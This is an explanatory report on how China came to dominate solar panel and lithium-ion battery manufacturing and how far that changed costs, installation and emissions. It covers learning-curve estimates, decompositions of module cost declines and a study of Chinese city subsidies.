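# China's solar and battery investment and its effect on decarbonisation and climate risk

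## The claim and how China came to dominate solar panel and battery manufacturing

China makes about four-fifths of the world's solar panels and well over four-fifths of its lithium-ion batteries. In 2001, when it joined the World Trade Organization, it accounted for less than 1 per cent of solar production, according to Nahm's *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?* (2023). As the industry grew, prices fell. The average world price of a solar panel dropped by about 90 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and that of a battery pack by about 80 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026*.

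People draw two different claims from these facts. The weak one is that Chinese investment made panels and batteries cheaper than they would otherwise have been. The strong one is that, by doing so, China changed humanity's odds of avoiding severe warming. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second, because five causal links lie between the factory and the long-run future:

1. Investment to cost. Firms and governments pay for factories, production grows, and the cost of each unit falls.
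2. Cost to installation. Cheaper equipment leads power companies, households and drivers to buy more of it, as far as grids, finance and regulation allow.
3. Installation to emissions. A panel or an electric car reduces carbon dioxide emissions only if it displaces coal, gas or oil that someone would have burned, and making it produces emissions too.
4. Emissions to warming. Lower total emissions mean less warming, though how much less is uncertain.
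5. Warming to long-run risk. Less warming reduces the chance of outcomes bad enough to damage humanity's prospects for centuries, provided that chance was appreciable to begin with.

The strong claim depends on all five links, rather than only the first as the weak claim does, and the effect can shrink at each. As a hypothetical example, if Chinese manufacturing explained half of the fall in panel prices, and falling prices explained half of the growth in installation, China would be responsible for roughly a quarter of that growth. The effect on emissions would also depend on what the extra panels displaced.

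At every link, the investment's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. For example, a shipload of Chinese panels that arrived in Spain in 2008 added less than its full output to the world's supply of solar power, because Spain was then paying generously for solar electricity, and German or Japanese factories would have filled some of the same orders at a higher price. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so any figure for China's contribution is an estimate that depends on assumptions about it.

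### Cells, modules, packs and units

A solar cell is a thin slice of treated silicon in which light drives an electric current. Manufacturers purify silicon from quartz into polysilicon, cast that into ingots, saw the ingots into wafers, and etch and print the wafers to make cells. They then wire the cells together under glass, usually in an aluminium frame, to make a module, which most people call a solar panel. Nahm notes that these crystalline silicon panels made up 95 per cent of world sales in 2021.

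Unlike a solar cell, a lithium-ion battery cell stores energy, which it does by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, an anode (usually graphite) and a cathode (a compound of lithium and other metals). A battery pack is a set of these cells with casing and electronics. The cheapest common cathode material is lithium iron phosphate (LFP).

This report uses two units that newspapers often confuse. The gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, measures power, the rate at which a device delivers energy. A large nuclear reactor delivers about one gigawatt. The gigawatt-hour (GWh) measures energy, and is the amount one gigawatt delivers in an hour. The difference matters most for storage. The IEA estimates that the world's stationary batteries reached about 270 GW at the end of 2025, overtaking pumped hydropower, which stores energy by pumping water uphill and has a little under 200 GW. But the batteries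 could store only about 625 GWh, enough for about two hours and twenty minutes at full output, while pumped hydropower could store roughly 8,500 GWh. Solar capacity in gigawatts is the output in full sun, so a gigawatt of panels yields far less energy in a year than a gigawatt of nuclear plant. Sellers therefore price solar modules per watt of peak output and battery packs per kilowatt-hour of storage.

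### An export industry built by cities

Silicon solar cells were first used on spacecraft. American researchers led their development, and Chinese researchers made their first cell in 1958, but China produced few cells for decades afterwards. Gallagher and Zhang (2013), in *Innovation and Technology Transfer Across Global Value Chains*, put the country's production capacity at 4.5 megawatts a year until 2002. The large manufacturers were Japanese. As late as 2006, Sharp was the biggest in the world, and Kyocera, Sanyo and Mitsubishi were in the top six.

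German payments turned solar panels from a niche product into an industry. Germany guaranteed owners a fixed price for each unit of electricity they fed into the grid, an arrangement called a feed-in tariff, and improved the terms in 2004. Spain also offered generous payments. Demand jumped, and a group of new Chinese firms was able to meet it.

Chinese solar manufacturers acquired their knowledge from abroad, through people and machinery. Nahm identifies the University of New South Wales in Australia as by far the most important source of basic technology for the Chinese industry. The chief executive of Suntech and the chief technology officer of Yingli, two early leaders, both took doctorates there. By 2000, the German company Centrotherm was selling complete production lines to Chinese customers, who therefore did not need to develop the core technology themselves. Gallagher and Zhang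 report that one leading manufacturer imported 80 per cent of its cell-making equipment, mostly from Germany and the United States. The main patents on module assembly had already expired.

City governments often provided the early capital. Wuxi invested $6 million in Suntech in 2001 for three-quarters of the equity, and Suntech opened its first production line, with a capacity of 10 megawatts a year, in 2002. Other local governments offered industrial parks, subsidised land, tax breaks and discounted electricity, as Ilaria Mazzocco recounts in MacroPolo's *Cheap Solar (Part 2)*. Local officials wanted solar factories for the growth and jobs, which counted towards their promotion, and climate was a minor consideration. Beijing helped with research grants and high-technology zones, but Nahm argues that it mostly reacted to what the provinces and cities had started, contrary to the common belief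 in a national master plan.

By 2007 China was the world's largest solar manufacturer, but hardly any of its output stayed in the country. Chinese factories made 1.34 GW of modules that year, and China installed 0.02 GW. Trina Solar, another early firm, earned half its 2007 revenue in Spain, nearly a third in Germany and 2 per cent in China.

It is harder to work out what would have happened without China's investment because many cities made risky investments separately, rather than following a single Chinese decision. Those investments succeeded because European electricity customers and taxpayers were paying for the products.

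### Glut, tariffs and a home market

The financial crisis of 2008–09 showed how much China's solar industry depended on foreign subsidies. Spain cut its payments, and its share of Trina's revenue fell from 50 per cent to 12 per cent in two years. Chinese manufacturers still kept expanding. Trina quadrupled its module capacity between 2009 and 2012, even though China's solar factories were running at just under half of capacity by 2011.

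Bank credit made this possible. State-owned banks opened $47 billion in credit lines to wind and solar firms in 2010–12, according to press reports cited by Nahm, although the firms had drawn only a fraction by the end of 2011. Municipal governments often guaranteed the loans. When Trina broke the conditions of one loan in 2011 and again in 2012, the lenders waived them. There is little public evidence that interest rates were far below market rates; the known ones ranged from 2.5 to 8.5 per cent. Low rates may have helped the firms less than continued access to credit when a commercial lender would probably have stopped lending.

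Foreign competitors suffered badly. Q-Cells, the German firm that had ranked first in the world in 2008, went bankrupt in 2012. The glut hurt Chinese manufacturers too, and Suntech went bankrupt in 2013. In 2012 the United States imposed tariffs of at least 31 per cent on Chinese panels, saying that China was subsidising them unfairly, and the European Union followed with duties in 2013. Chinese firms responded by moving some assembly to South-East Asia, but kept using Chinese wafers there. The EU let its duties lapse in 2018, while the United States added more.

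The Chinese government then created demand at home to replace the demand lost in Europe. It began subsidising installations in 2009, and in August 2011 announced a national feed-in tariff of 1.15 yuan (about 18 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for projects approved before a cutoff date. The share of Trina's revenue that came from China rose from 4 per cent in 2010 to 33 per cent in 2013, and by 2015 China had more solar capacity than any other country. The government then cut the payments each year, and from 2018 made developers bid against one another for new projects.

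Sony of Japan sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and Japanese and Korean companies led the early market, which was mostly for portable electronics. BYD, founded in Shenzhen in 1995, made mobile phone batteries before it bought a carmaker in 2003. CATL, founded in Ningde in 2011, grew out of another maker of batteries for consumer devices. Both companies then grew with the electric vehicle market, which the central government promoted with far more targeted policies than it had ever applied to solar. CATL's operating profit in 2024 exceeded $8.5 billion, over ten times the combined operating profit of the next three Chinese battery companies.

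### China's share of each stage

*The Global Diffusion of Clean Technology* (Gentile, Hémous and Khoban, 2023) reports that China's share of world solar module shipments rose from 1 per cent in 2004 to 71 per cent in 2022. Shares of capacity, meaning what factories could make, differ from shares of output, and sources often switch between them. China had around 85 per cent of capacity in the solar supply chain and 80 per cent in the lithium-ion battery supply chain in 2024, according to the IEA's *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness*. The best recent figures for output and supply are in the IEA's *Recent trends* and *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026).

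| Stage | China's share | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar: polysilicon | about 90% | supply, 2024 | IEA |
| Solar: wafers | about 90% (95% of capacity) | supply, 2024 | IEA, IEA |
| Solar: cells | 81% | production, early 2020s | Nahm |
| Solar: modules | 80% | supply, 2024 | IEA |
| Battery: refined lithium, cobalt and graphite | over 70% | processing | IEA |
| Battery: anode materials | 97% | capacity, 2024 | IEA |
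| Battery: all lithium-ion batteries | well over 80% | production, 2025 | IEA |
| Battery: LFP type only | almost all | capacity | IEA |

In both industries, China's dominance tends to be greatest in intermediate goods. A country can assemble its own modules or packs and still depend on Chinese wafers or anodes. One wafer factory in Inner Mongolia could supply all the solar demand of the European Union and India. These shares are based on factory location, so they understate the reach of Chinese companies, which own much of the solar manufacturing capacity outside China.

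### How much China invests, and in what

In Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026), Myllyvirta and Schaepe put total spending across China's clean-energy economy in 2025 at 7.2 trillion yuan ($1.0 trillion). Most of that money did not go into making panels or batteries.

| Investment in China, 2025 | Billion yuan | Billion US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Solar factories | 506 | 70 |
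| Battery factories | 277 | 38 |
| Electric vehicle factories | 1,643 | 228 |
| Solar power stations | 1,182 | 164 |
| Wind, nuclear and hydroelectric plants | 935 | 129 |
| Grids, storage and vehicle charging | 1,132 | 158 |
| Railways | 902 | 125 |
| Energy efficiency services | 620 | 86 |

Investment in solar and battery factories came to 783 billion yuan, about 11 per cent of the total. This is the first link in the causal chain. Spending on solar power stations belongs to the second link because it buys equipment rather than the factories that make it, though a large home market also keeps those factories busy.

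Even the figures for factory investment are uncertain. The IEA puts worldwide investment in factories for six clean technologies, including electric cars, at under $200 billion in 2024, with more than three-quarters of it in batteries and electric cars. That leaves less than $50 billion for solar and the other technologies, whereas Carbon Brief's figure for Chinese solar factories alone in that year is 662 billion yuan, or roughly $90 billion. Carbon Brief also includes demand for inputs such as metals and chemicals, but that may not explain the whole gap. Sources also disagree on the trend. The IEA describes a gentle decline in world factory investment since 2023, while the foreword to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that it roughly halved. It seems safe to say that China has recently spent tens of billions of dollars a year on solar and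 battery factories, and perhaps a little over $100 billion. The IEA's estimate that China accounts for about 70 per cent of the world's clean-technology factory investment since 2020 is probably more reliable than any of the absolute sums.

### The price of a module

The standard long-run record, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), joins three sources end to end, with one break at 2004 and another at 2010, after which it follows prices in Europe. A version in 2019 dollars, Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, runs from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. For the latest year, TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* carries an industry survey's figure of $0.09, up 9 per cent on 2024. With two earlier prices from Gallagher and Zhang, the years of China's rise look like this:

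| Year | Dollars per watt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 4.25 | Gallagher and Zhang |
| Late 2011 | just under 1.00 | Gallagher and Zhang |
| 2019 | 0.38 | Our World in Data |
| 2024 | about 0.08 | derived from TaiyangNews |
| 2025 | 0.09 | TaiyangNews |

Solar cell prices in China had started similarly high but fell from 40 yuan per watt (close to $5) in 2000 to 4.5 yuan in 2012.

Module prices fell by about 98 per cent from 2006 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, but the cost of making a module fell by less, because prices were unusually high at the start of the period and unusually low at the end. Polysilicon was scarce between 2004 and early 2008. Its price peaked at around $500 a kilogram in 2008 and dropped to about $50 by the end of 2009, so buyers in 2006 were paying a shortage premium. Buyers in 2024 benefited from oversupply instead. After China's leaders pledged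 in 2020 to cut emissions, local governments again gave solar firms generous land, tax and financing incentives, as CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* describes, and module prices halved in 2023 and fell by a further quarter in 2024. By late 2025 China could make about 1,200 GW of modules a year, while the world installed about 650 GW. The ten largest Chinese manufacturers together lost more than $4.5 billion in 2024, so part of the recent fall in price reflected losses borne by their shareholders and lenders rather than cheaper production.

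## Why costs fall as production grows

The first link in the chain, from investment to cost, rests largely on a regularity that Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described in 1936. Wright observed that the cost of building a particular model of aeroplane in a particular factory fell as a power of the number the factory had built so far. Economists have since found the same pattern in whole industries, and call it Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve:

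C(x) = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (everything made to date), C(x) is the unit cost at that point, and C₀ is the unit cost at some earlier total x₀. The exponent b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 per cent whether cumulative production rises from 100 units to 200 or from one million to two million.

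*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019, while module prices fell by 91 per cent. Installed capacity is a fair proxy for cumulative production, and it doubled about 7.4 times (2^7.4 ≈ 173). The price ended at 0.09 of its starting value, so b = ln(1/0.09) / ln(173) = 0.47, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.47), or about 28 per cent.

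That rate is high compared with solar's longer history. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the long-run rate since the 1970s at about 20 per cent. *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions…* (Nemet, 2006) gives 26 per cent using one survey of module prices and 17 per cent using another, so the long-run estimate depends on the data used. Small differences in the rate compound with each doubling. At 20 per cent, 7.4 doublings would have cut the price by 81 per cent instead of 91, and a panel in 2019 would have cost about twice as much as it did.

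Several things could explain the difference. Polysilicon was becoming scarce in 2004, and the shortage was long over by 2019. Silicon probably doesn't explain all of it, because *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) accounts for its price separately and still finds learning rates of 20 per cent in Germany, 26 per cent in the United States and 33 per cent in China for roughly the same years. Profit margins probably also shrank as the rush of subsidised European orders gave way to overcapacity. Laboratories made cells more efficient, and factories became far larger. A rate calculated from only the first and last years also depends on anything unusual about either year.

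### What made modules cheaper

Wright's law describes how fast costs fall without explaining why. To find the causes, Nemet and, separately, Kavlak and colleagues used engineering data on how much silicon a module contained, how much of the sunlight it converted, and how large the typical factory was.

Nemet tracked seven such factors year by year from 1975 to 2001 and calculated how much each would have changed the cost per watt. Doubling a module's efficiency halves its cost per watt, other things being equal, because the same materials and labour yield twice the power. For factory size, Nemet borrowed an exponent of 0.18 from the semiconductor industry, so a factory ten times larger makes each watt for about a third less.

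Kavlak and colleagues started from an equation for the whole cost:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

The three terms in the numerator are costs per module, and yield is the share of output fit to sell. Silicon cost depends on the price of polysilicon, the thickness of the wafers and the amount lost in sawing. Other materials, such as glass and metal paste, cost more as the area grows. Plant costs cover electricity, labour, maintenance and depreciation, and a factory ten times larger cuts these costs by 46 per cent per module. The researchers applied the equation to 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a module cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

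Because the factors multiply one another, their separate effects do not simply add up to the total. Kavlak and colleagues therefore split the fall using logarithms. Module efficiency, for instance, rose from 8 to 13 per cent between 1980 and 2001, an increase of 0.49 in its natural logarithm. Multiplying that by a suitable average of the cost over the period, about $12.30 per watt, gives roughly $6, or 24 per cent of the $25 fall. The same procedure for the other factors gives these shares, with Nemet's for comparison:

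| Cause of the fall in module cost | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 30% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Cheaper silicon | 12% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per module | 3% | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Cheaper other materials | not modelled | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
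| Higher yield | 2% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other and unexplained | 7% | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The two studies disagree sharply about the contribution of factory size between 1980 and 2001. Nemet applied economies of scale to all costs, whereas Kavlak and colleagues applied them only to plant costs. In Nemet's data, the average factory grew more than a hundredfold, from 125 kilowatts a year to 14 megawatts. Kavlak and colleagues started with a larger factory in 1980 and measured size in modules instead of watts, to avoid counting growth in each module's power under both efficiency and factory size. On that measure, the typical factory grew less than fivefold. Their accounting is more careful, but the estimated contribution of factory size still needs a wide margin of error, because the data for 1980 are thin and the estimate can change from 43 per cent to 8 per cent depending on the method.

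The 2001–2012 column is the important one for China, because its firms rose to dominance in those years. The typical factory grew from 13 megawatts a year to 1,000, and larger factories became the biggest cause of lower costs. This is hard to see in the shares for the whole period, because $25 of the $28 fall in costs came before 2001, when China made hardly any solar panels. In percentage terms, however, costs fell faster from 2001 to 2012, by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent before 2001.

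Kavlak and colleagues grouped the technical causes by the kind of activity behind them. Over the whole period, they attributed 59 per cent of the fall to research and development, 22 per cent to economies of scale and only 7 per cent to learning-by-doing, defined narrowly as small improvements from repeating routine work. For 2001–2012, they attributed between 40 and 50 per cent each to research and scale. The grouping involves judgement. For example, they credited learning-by-doing only with higher yield, though practice on the factory floor may also have helped firms make larger wafers and waste less silicon.

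Nemet, too, doubted that experience explained much of the fall in costs. Mitsubishi Electric went from almost no solar production in 1997 to 12 megawatts in 2000. Germany's Q-Cells opened a 12-megawatt line in 2001 and reached 50 megawatts within two years. Neither had much manufacturing experience to draw on. They needed capital and a willingness to bet on future demand. If the same was true in China, the cities and state banks that financed large factories may have done more to lower costs than their workers' accumulated skill. The pattern described by Wright's law would appear in either case, because large factories also produce many panels.

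Demand subsidies indirectly caused much of the fall in solar module costs by giving firms a reason to expand. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to stimulate the market caused about 60 per cent of the cost reduction from 1980 to 2012, on the rough assumption that private firms did half of the useful research. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would still be a little under a third. Both estimates combine the effects of policies in many countries, including Germany's feed-in tariff, so they do not measure China's contribution.

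Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this kind of accounting leaves out chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The objection has some merit, because the table has no line for a Chinese engineer who took a doctorate in Sydney and then found a city government willing to invest $6 million. A decomposition can show that larger factories lowered costs, but not whether someone else would have built them if that engineer had not.

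### Which way the causation runs

Even a perfect fit between cumulative production and cost would not show which caused the other. Higher production lowers costs, but lower costs also raise production, because cheaper panels sell better. Some cost reductions also have causes unrelated to the number of panels made. For example, solar manufacturers adopted methods for growing and slicing silicon crystals that the semiconductor industry had developed.

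In 2014 the economist William Nordhaus set out both problems in a short model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate. Cost depends on cumulative production Z and on time t:

c = c₀ Z^(−b) e^(−at)

The term a is the rate at which costs would fall anyway, through progress elsewhere. Demand grows at a rate d of its own accord, and rises by a further ε per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. Suppose that price equals cost and that everything grows steadily. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production, and ignores time, will then find an exponent of

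(a + bd) / (d + aε)

This equals the true exponent, b, only if a is zero. In a hypothetical industry, experience has no effect on costs, so b is zero. Outside progress cuts costs by 10 per cent a year, demand grows by 20 per cent a year at constant prices, and each 1 per cent cut in price adds 1 per cent to sales. Sales therefore grow by 30 per cent a year while costs fall by 10 per cent, which gives an estimated exponent of one-third. That is a learning rate of 21 per cent, about the same as solar's long-run figure, although the true exponent is zero. A government that subsidised extra production because of this estimate would not reduce costs by doing so.

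Adding time to the analysis usually fails to separate its effect from that of experience. When production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production does too, and its logarithm follows nearly a straight line through time. Experience and time then move so closely together that small changes in method produce large changes in the estimates. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2006 study of renewable energy by Papineau, who found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience.

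American arms production in the Second World War is a useful test because the government cared relatively little about price, and output fell as well as rose. In 1940 the government's criteria for awarding contracts included price. By March 1942 the War Production Board had reduced them to three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities free for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. Orders changed with the needs of the war. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September, and had cut output sharply by the next spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, which suggests that accumulated production mattered more than the current rate of output.

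Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data. The first records hours of labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third follows contract prices for branches of the War Department. In each, they estimated how fast costs fell with experience and how fast they fell with time alone. With their exponents turned into learning rates, the results are:

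| Wartime data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the passage of time each explain about half of the fall in cost. This is good evidence that extra production lowers costs, but by less than a simple experience curve implies.

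The split is less precise than it looks in the table. Experience has its largest share when progress is measured by labour hours, but firms were also installing new machinery, which reduces labour more than total cost. In the contract-price data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is given its own time trend, though this test is weak because there are so few series. The researchers also had to estimate how much of each product firms had made before the war. Other plausible estimates often give time a larger share, up to about 70 per cent.

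War orders also depended somewhat on cost. An efficient supplier could hope for more work, and commanders may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Lafond and colleagues also could not obtain monthly figures for research spending, so "experience" in their results includes the effect of any research that grew along with production.

The result may not apply to solar panels, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in bulk, whereas solar firms kept redesigning their cells. The effect of experience also varied widely even among weapons. As a rough illustration, suppose the even split held for modules between 2004 and 2019. Outside progress would have cut prices by about 70 per cent, to 30 per cent of their 2004 level, and the growth in production would have cut what remained by another 70 per cent, to 9 per cent of that level. Without the experience gained from production,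 buyers in 2019 would have paid more than three times as much. That is a large effect, but it comes from production worldwide and all the subsidies behind it, of which China's were a part.

### Cost and price

Wright's law concerns cost, but most studies of solar power use prices, because firms publish their prices but not their costs. The difference between the two is the profit margin, which changes with competition and can be negative.

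Solar module prices in the late 1970s show how a change in customers can look like very fast learning. Nemet's seven factors explain almost all of the fall in prices after 1980, but they leave 54 per cent of the fall between 1975 and 1979 unexplained. Satellites' share of the market fell from 96 per cent in 1974 to about a third by 1979, and satellite builders paid two and a half times as much per watt as buyers on the ground. That shift alone could account for $22 of the $28 per watt that the seven factors leave unexplained. Some of the higher price reflected quality, since satellite panels had to work for perhaps 20 years without maintenance, while manufacturers in the early 1980s were aiming for about five years on the ground. Some of it was probably profit margin, which competition then eroded as the number of American manufacturers rose from two to about 20.

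Profit margins can also hide the effect of learning on costs. During the silicon shortage of 2005–08, modules stayed expensive even as manufacturers built larger factories and cut thinner wafers. Kavlak and colleagues therefore used costs instead of prices and chose years on either side of the shortage.

A price war makes production costs appear to fall faster than they do. A manufacturer that has already paid for its factory gains by selling at any price above the cost of materials, wages and power, even if it never recovers the cost of the building and machines. When many firms have built too much capacity, each has a reason to undercut the others, and prices can fall below the full cost of production. Overcapacity usually follows a burst of factory building, so prices collapse just as cumulative production is growing fastest. The drop in prices can then be mistaken for the drop in costs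 expected under Wright's law.

Chinese module prices halved in 2023. If cumulative production grew by 40 per cent that year, about half a doubling, the implied learning rate would be 76 per cent, nearly four times the long-run figure. No known improvement in manufacturing was that fast, and the large losses that followed in 2024 suggest that prices fell because margins shrank.

Cost reductions from techniques such as sawing thinner wafers will last, but the low margins caused by the glut will recover once enough firms close or cut production. The small rise in module prices in 2025 may be the start of that recovery. Extending the price trend from 2023 and 2024 would therefore predict panels cheaper than factories can profitably make them. The panels sold at a loss will still produce electricity for decades, so even a temporary glut can have a lasting effect on emissions.

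## What local subsidies in China did to solar output, innovation and prices

*Ray of Hope?*, a 2026 US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, compares Chinese cities that subsidised solar firms with the majority that did not. This comparison can help separate the effect of China's subsidies from that of other countries' subsidies, which worldwide figures cannot do. The paper attributes about half of the fall in solar prices to local subsidies. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that production subsidies made local solar industries grow, but the estimate of their effect on national prices depends much more on assumptions.

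### Finding the subsidies

Probably no single office kept a list of what cities paid, so the researchers worked from PKULaw, a database of Chinese laws and regulations going back to 1949. They read about 2,000 documents on solar power and picked out those that promised a definite sum of money. They found 78 subsidies, the first from 2007. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had offered at least one. (A Chinese city in this sense is an administrative region, countryside included, with about 4.5 million people on average.)

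The researchers sorted the subsidies by purpose, and some documents served more than one:

- 27 supported production. Hefei, for instance, offered 12 per cent of the cost of a new production line.
- 12 supported innovation. Guilin paid 10,000 yuan to any firm whose research centre won provincial certification.
- 61 supported demand. Beijing offered 1 yuan per watt of solar power installed in the city.

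Most early subsidies were for production, and demand subsidies became common only after 2010. By 2020, 19 cities had subsidised production, 10 of those had also subsidised innovation, and 30 had subsidised demand. Documents that encouraged solar power without offering money had no measurable effect on the industry.

The focus on cities fits Nahm's account of the industry and a wider pattern in Chinese industrial policy. In a 2025 study cited by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, Fang, Li and Lu examined more than 770,000 Chinese industrial policy documents and found that 84 per cent came from governments below the national level.

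The researchers identified 1,718 Chinese panel manufacturers from the directories of ENF, a market research company. They matched these firms to patent filings, company accounts and customs records, and added up the figures for each city. The patent and revenue data run from 2004 to 2020, but the export data end in 2016 and the factory capacity data in 2013.

### Building a comparison for each city

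Simply comparing cities with and without subsidies would be misleading, because a city with promising solar firms may have been more likely to subsidise them. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, which works like this:

1. Group the subsidising cities by the year of their first subsidy.
2. Take the cities that never subsidised solar, and find a weighted average of them whose patents (or revenue, or exports) moved in parallel with the group's before the subsidy. The levels can differ as long as the movements match.
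3. Weight the earlier years too, giving more influence to those that most resemble the later period in the unsubsidised cities.
4. Subtract the change in the weighted average from the change in the subsidising cities.
5. Average the answers for all the groups, counting each in proportion to its number of cities.

As a hypothetical example, if patents rose from 10 to 30 a year in the subsidising cities and from 4 to 14 in the weighted average of comparison cities, the estimated effect of the subsidy would be 20 minus 10, or 10 patents a year.

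This is the true effect only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the subsidy. For the cities that began subsidies in 2007, the researchers had just three earlier years to match, a short period for judging a trend. In slides for a July 2026 conference, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that trends in some outcomes differed mildly before the subsidies began, which the weighting is meant to correct.

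The method also assumes that no other help for solar firms arrived in the same cities at the same time as the subsidies. A mayor who introduced a solar subsidy might also have pressed a state-owned bank to lend to the same firms, and the estimated effect of the subsidy would then include the effect of the loans. The researchers looked for signs of a general boom in the subsidising cities and found no jump in income per person or in total patents, most of which are unrelated to solar power. However, this check cannot detect help that went only to solar firms. The estimate for total patents is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from roughly a 60 per cent fall to a doubling.

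Finally, one city's subsidy must not affect the cities in the comparison group. This condition probably fails, which would make the subsidies look less effective than they were. According to the July 2026 slides, solar firms in cities next to a subsidising city filed about 45 per cent more patents than they otherwise would have. If knowledge spread between cities, the comparison cities did better than they would have without subsidies anywhere. Removing these neighbours from the comparison raises the estimated effect on patents from 64 per cent to about 100 per cent. However, whole regions may have been booming for other reasons, in which case the main result may overstate the effect of the subsidies.

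### What happened in the subsidising cities

In the researchers' preferred estimate, a subsidy of any type raised the number of patents filed by a city's solar firms by 64 per cent, or 8.4 more a year for a city with the average of 13.1. The number of solar firms rose by just over 20 per cent, and revenue, factory capacity and exports grew by more.

Several checks suggest that the rise in patents reflects real innovation, even though patents are easier to obtain in China than in the United States or Europe. The effect of subsidies is larger when patents are weighted by how often later patents cite them. Subsidies had no clear effect on design patents, which protect only a product's appearance, but they increased patents for cheaper or more reliable ways of making panels, which the researchers take as a sign of learning-by-doing. One such patent describes a metal grid for solar cells that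 needs less silver paste, and another describes a trolley for moving cells without damaging them. Firms' revenue also rose relative to the capital they used.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Most cities had no solar patents, revenue or exports in most years, and logarithms, the usual tool for estimating percentage effects, do not exist for zero. The researchers instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which is zero when y is zero and tracks the logarithm when y is large. The drawback is that a city's first few sales can count for a great deal, and how much depends on whether the data are in yuan or millions of yuan. The researchers therefore also estimated the effects directly in patents, firms, money and megawatts:

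| Yearly effect on a subsidising city | Any subsidy | Demand | Production | Production and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents by solar firms | 6 | −7 | 20* | 26 |
| Number of solar firms | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Revenue, million yuan | 135 | −1 | 329* | 397* |
| Panel capacity, megawatts | 320* | 139 | 367* | 481* |
| Exports, million US dollars | 22 | 5 | 27* | 32 |

*Distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 per cent level.

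The effect of "any subsidy" on patents is now about 6 a year, but the margin of error includes zero. The effect on revenue falls to 135 million yuan, compared with 371 million when the researchers apply their preferred percentage to the average city. The patent estimate is also no longer statistically significant if the researchers use one set of weights for all outcomes instead of a separate set for each. The 64 per cent figure is therefore fragile. The effects of production subsidies on patents, revenue and capacity hold in both checks, so they are more reliable.

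These results also hold in most of the researchers' other tests. Assigning output to the cities where firms had factories, rather than headquarters, lowers the estimated effect on capacity but leaves it clearly positive. From 2013, Beijing set different feed-in tariffs for three zones according to how sunny they were. Within the zone that contains most of the cities, production subsidies still raised patents and revenue, but the estimated effect on exports is much smaller and no longer certain.

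The gains lasted at least 13 years after a city's first subsidy. They keep growing in the combined results, but this is partly because cities that adopted subsidies early gained more than those that adopted them later. Within a fixed group of cities, the gains level off.

These 13 years of gains may have depended on subsidies that continued throughout. The legal database does not reliably record when subsidies ended, so the researchers treat each one as permanent, and the great majority of cities still reported having a policy in 2020. The gains would strongly support industrial policy if the subsidies had been temporary, because the usual case for helping a young industry is that it will later thrive on its own.

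### Which subsidies worked

Production subsidies clearly increased local solar manufacturing, but demand subsidies alone hardly did, probably because panels are easy to transport. A household in Changsha that received the city's bonus for solar electricity could buy panels made in Wuxi, so the manufacturing jobs and patents went elsewhere.

Demand subsidies may still have done a lot for the industry as a whole, because the method measures differences between cities and cannot detect a benefit that all of them share. For the same reason, it cannot measure the effect of Germany's feed-in tariff. The comparison group is another problem, because provincial governments also subsidised demand, in regions covering 101 cities. When the researchers drop those cities, the estimated effect of a city's own demand subsidy on revenue rises from 6 per cent to about 65 per cent, although it remains uncertain.

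Demand subsidies reduced the concentration of fine particles in a city's air by about 3 per cent, presumably because local solar power replaced some coal. Production and innovation subsidies had no clear effect on air quality.

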